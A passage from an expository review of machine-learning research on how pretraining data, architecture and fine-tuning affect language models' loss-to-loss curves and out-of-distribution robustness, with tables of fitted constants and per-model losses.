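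Shi and colleagues' objection to the CLIP results applies here too, because zero-shot models never trained on SQuAD. Zero-shot and in-context models also had no extra robustness on SearchQA, which pairs Jeopardy! questions with Google results, except for two of the larger models, GPT-J and OPT-175B.

The survey provides less evidence about pretraining data. The architectures it compares were pretrained on different corpora, which Awadalla and colleagues list as a limitation because a difference in data could hide an effect of architecture. But the two effects would have to cancel out for all the models to fall on one line. A simpler reading is that neither matters much once a model has been fine-tuned on SQuAD. To find out how the corpus affects a model before fine-tuning, we need models that differ only in their corpus and a measure that works without task training.

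### Predicting one loss from another

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to each token that came next, so a lower loss is better. Researchers can compute this loss on any text.

In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024), Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues found that a model's losses on two datasets follow a shifted power law:

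L_y(f) ≈ K · (L_x(f) − E_x)^κ + E_y

- f is a model with a given number of parameters, trained on a given number of tokens from one pretraining dataset.
- L_x(f) and L_y(f) are its losses on datasets x and y.
- E_x and E_y are the irreducible losses, which models trained on that pretraining dataset would approach on x and y with unlimited size and unlimited data.
- K and κ are fitted constants. K sets the scale and κ the curvature.

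To estimate E_x and E_y, they first fit a separate curve for each dataset that relates its loss to model size and number of training tokens. They then fit K and κ. Subtracting the irreducible losses and taking logarithms gives

ln(L_y − E_y) ≈ κ · ln(L_x − E_x) + ln K

which is a straight line with slope κ. The shifted logarithm does the same job here as the logit or probit does for accuracies.

Two of their fits show what κ means. Both are for models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. HellaSwag asks a model to choose a sensible continuation of a short text, and ARC-Easy has school science questions. For HellaSwag, K = 0.93, κ = 1.08 and E_y = 2.12. For ARC-Easy, K = 4.68, κ = 0.36 and E_y = 0.07. With E_x = 1.97, the formula predicts these losses:

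| Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Predicted loss on HellaSwag | Predicted loss on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 3.59 | 5.52 |
| 3.0 | 3.08 | 4.80 |
| 2.5 | 2.59 | 3.79 |

On HellaSwag, each 0.5 reduction in pretraining loss lowers test loss by about 0.5. On ARC-Easy, where κ is well below 1, the first 0.5 reduction lowers test loss by 0.72 and the second by 1.01. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that such questions resemble rare parts of the pretraining data, which only larger or longer-trained models learn. When models trained on ordinary web text are tested on program code, their gains on code instead shrink as they improve on web text.

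The study covers 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, trained on six datasets. The curves also predicted the losses of 3.3-billion-parameter models trained with 20 times as much computation as any model used to fit them. Irreducible losses are hard to estimate because no model reaches them, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that errors in these estimates cause many of the poor fits.

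### Why the loss replaces accuracy

HellaSwag and ARC-Easy are multiple-choice tests, and scoring them by accuracy can hide a model's progress. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 1% and a wrong answer 10%, and further training raises the correct answer to 5%. The model still chooses wrongly, so its accuracy doesn't change, but −ln(p) for the correct answer falls from 4.6 to 3.0. Accuracy on a hard test can stay at chance level over a wide range of pretraining losses before it starts to rise. A power law can't describe that flat stretch, because it predicts an error rate that keeps growing as pretraining loss increases.

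Brandfonbrener and colleagues present each multiple-choice question as text to complete and measure the loss on the correct answer alone. This leaves out the wrong options, which also affect accuracy. To check whether this loss could stand in for accuracy, they plotted error rates against it. Models from all six pretraining datasets fell roughly on one trend for each test, with possible exceptions at high loss. So pretraining data seems to change accuracy on these tests mostly by changing the loss on the correct answer.

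Their fits already suggested that the data matters. The estimated irreducible loss on HellaSwag is 2.12 for models trained on FineWeb-Edu and 2.48 for models trained on StarCoder, a code dataset. But every model had the same architecture and nearly the same training recipe, so the study couldn't compare the effect of data with that of other choices.

### Changing one part of training at a time

Some of the researchers who had removed sketches from CLIP's training data made that comparison in *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025). They used over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They trained Llama and Mamba models from scratch and added public models, including several GPT models. Llama is a transformer, which relates each token directly to earlier ones, while Mamba is a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the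 text forward.

Checkpoints from one training setup trace out one loss-to-loss curve. The researchers changed one part of the setup, trained new models, and checked whether these fell on the old curve. They measured the size of a shift by the area between the two fitted curves:

| What changed | Options compared | Area between curves |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | FineWeb-Edu, C4 (cleaned web pages), The Pile (a mixture of sources) | 0.22 |
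| Tokenizer | Vocabularies of about 128,000 and 50,000 tokens | 0.01 |
| Architecture | Llama, Mamba, GPT | 0.02 |
| Model size | Different depths and widths | 0.02 |
| Context length | 1,024, 2,048 and 3,076 tokens | 0.02 |
| Optimizer settings | Learning rate, its schedule, weight decay | 0.02 |

Tokenizers, which split text into tokens, can produce different numbers of tokens from the same text, so the researchers measured loss in bits per byte, which is the total loss divided by the text's length in bytes. The areas span 2 units on the horizontal axis, so changing the data moved the curve by about 0.11 bits per byte on average, and each of the other changes moved it by about 0.01. The optimizer test covers less than its name suggests because most runs with Adam, one of the two planned optimizers, failed to converge and were left out of the comparison.

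The study also lists losses for individual models, which allow a comparison like the one between CLIP and a ResNet-101 with equal ImageNet accuracy. These models have about 420 million parameters and had seen about 8 billion tokens. PIQA, the additional test here, asks about everyday physical situations:

| Model | Training data | FineWeb-Edu loss | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy | Average of five tests |
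|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | C4 | 3.31 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 6.34 | 4.75 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.29 | 2.95 | 3.76 | 6.25 | 4.78 |
| Mamba | The Pile | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.14 | 6.07 | 4.70 |
| Llama | The Pile | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.18 | 5.96 | 4.68 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.01 | 3.94 | 5.27 | 3.88 |
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.02 | 3.96 | 5.73 | 4.04 |

The first four models have almost the same loss on FineWeb-Edu. On HellaSwag, the models trained on C4 have a loss about 0.3 lower than those trained on The Pile, while Llama and Mamba differ by at most 0.03. On PIQA, the gap between the datasets is larger, at about 0.4. On ARC-Easy the order reverses, and the models trained on The Pile have a loss almost 0.3 lower. Nguyen and colleagues found something similar for images, where no web source was best on every shift.

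The averages for C4 and The Pile are nearly equal because their strengths on different tests cancel out, while those for the two architectures trained on FineWeb-Edu differ by 0.16, mostly because of ARC-Easy. For that pair, architecture affects the average more than the choice between C4 and The Pile does. These comparisons use single checkpoints, and some of the tests are noisy. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the loss rises from 2.14 for a FineWeb-Edu Mamba model with 421 million parameters to 3.26 for a slightly smaller one with 368 million. The fitted curves are better evidence because each uses hundreds of checkpoints, but the claim that architecture has little effect is still safer for the overall trend than for every test.

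### Exceptions and limits

FineWeb's creators trained a group of public 1.7-billion-parameter models to compare datasets, and these deviated noticeably from the curve of Mayilvahanan and colleagues' own models trained on the same data. The FineWeb group's models have tied embeddings, meaning that one matrix both turns input tokens into vectors and scores the possible next tokens. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that this caused the deviation but didn't test it. If they are right, at least one ordinary design choice can shift the curve. Removing duplicates from The Pile also shifted the curve slightly, which fits the main result because deduplication changes the data.

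The models trained from scratch had at most 420 million parameters. The public ones go up to 20 billion, but the largest all trained on The Pile or its deduplicated version, so they don't allow a comparison between different corpora at that size. Mayilvahanan and colleagues consider it unlikely that larger models would behave differently. Their curves somewhat support this, because size made almost no difference within the range they tested, but that range is small by current standards.

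Text also has no matched pair of test sets like ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so the study compares the loss on general web text with the loss on multiple-choice tests, which differ from it in both format and content. The horizontal axis usually shows the FineWeb-Edu loss, even for models trained on C4 or The Pile, so it is an in-distribution loss for only one of the three corpora. In a similar situation, Shi and colleagues could reverse the order of two groups of image models by changing the ID test set. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the analysis with the C4 loss on the axis, and the choice of data still separated the curves. They didn't fit a joint baseline to the C4 and FineWeb-Edu losses, so we don't know how much of the separation would remain after controlling for both.

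A good fit also doesn't mean a model performs well. Mamba's loss on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, follows its fitted curve closely, even though the model never answers better than chance.

### Fine-tuned models from different corpora

Evidence against a strong role for pretraining data comes from research on a different problem, estimating OOD accuracy without labels. It builds on the match that *Agreement-on-the-Line* found between the agreement and accuracy lines of neural networks. Measuring agreement needs no correct answers, so the method works as follows:

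1. Run several models on labelled ID data and unlabelled OOD data.
2. For each pair of models, compute the share of identical predictions on each dataset.
3. Fit the line Φ⁻¹(agreement_OOD) = a · Φ⁻¹(agreement_ID) + b.
4. Put each model's ID accuracy into the same formula to estimate its OOD accuracy.

For ImageNetV2, *Agreement-on-the-Line* reports an agreement line with a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274, which gives an estimated OOD accuracy of 66.0% for a model with 76% ID accuracy. The line fitted to the true accuracies, with a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309, gives 64.0%. A low R² for the agreement line, which can be computed without labels, is a sign that the estimate is likely to be unreliable. On Camelyon17, this R² is only 0.23. The match between the two lines seems specific to neural networks, since other kinds of classifier follow the accuracy line but have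 different agreement lines.

Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model may be too similar for their agreement to predict OOD accuracy. If they make the same mistakes on shifted data, they keep agreeing while their accuracy falls, so the method overestimates OOD accuracy. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests three ways to make the copies differ: starting the output layer from different random weights, shuffling the training examples, and training on different subsets of the data. Only the random output layers reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. On SQuAD-style questions about Reddit posts, the average relative error of the estimates was 3.5% with random output layers, 9.6% with shuffled examples and 13.9% with different subsets.

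The researchers then grouped models pretrained on different data. They fine-tuned GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Llama 2 models, whose corpora include books, news, Reddit posts and The Pile, and tested them on shifts in question answering and in judging whether one sentence follows from another. All the models fell on the same accuracy line. The researchers note that this goes against the usual view that pretraining data influences effective robustness, and they suspect that the corpora were more alike than those of image models.

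Fine-tuning offers another explanation. All these models trained on the same task data before the test, and image models fine-tuned on ImageNet also move towards a common line, at least on ImageNetV2. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested their models without fine-tuning, so the corpus could have a large effect in their tests and a small one in models that have been fine-tuned. The small effect of the corpus in Awadalla and colleagues' survey also fits this explanation. Several of the shifts also reduced every model's accuracy only slightly, which leaves little room for differences between models. Fine-tuning the C4, FineWeb-Edu and Pile models on SQuAD would separate these explanations.

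### Larger models and later stages of training

A limited search found no 2026 study that repeats the interventions on larger language models. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) is less directly related and examines models trained on text descriptions of molecules. Their pretraining loss fell steadily with more parameters and data, but in some settings it didn't predict performance on downstream tasks.

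Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, studied 116 models of language, images, proteins and other data, looking for statistics of a model's weights that predict how much accuracy it loses under a shift. Within groups that share an architecture and a training method, the chosen statistic ordered 92% of pairs of models correctly, but a higher value went with a larger loss in some groups and a smaller loss in others. This reversal may mean that architecture matters more than Mayilvahanan and colleagues found, but it does not settle whether architecture moves a model off a loss-to-loss curve. The study measures the drop in accuracy, which varies with ID accuracy even among models on one trend line. The groups are also small, with 5 to 16 models each, and Bae and colleagues chose the statistic separately for each group.

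Most language models in everyday use also go through instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests, and often reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred or correct answers. The loss-to-loss studies cover models trained only to predict text. The nearest evidence on instruction tuning comes from *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, which included Alpaca and Vicuna, two instruction-tuned Llama models. After further fine-tuning on the test task, both fell on the same accuracy line as the other models, but that fine-tuning could have hidden an earlier difference. The comparison doesn't cover reinforcement learning.
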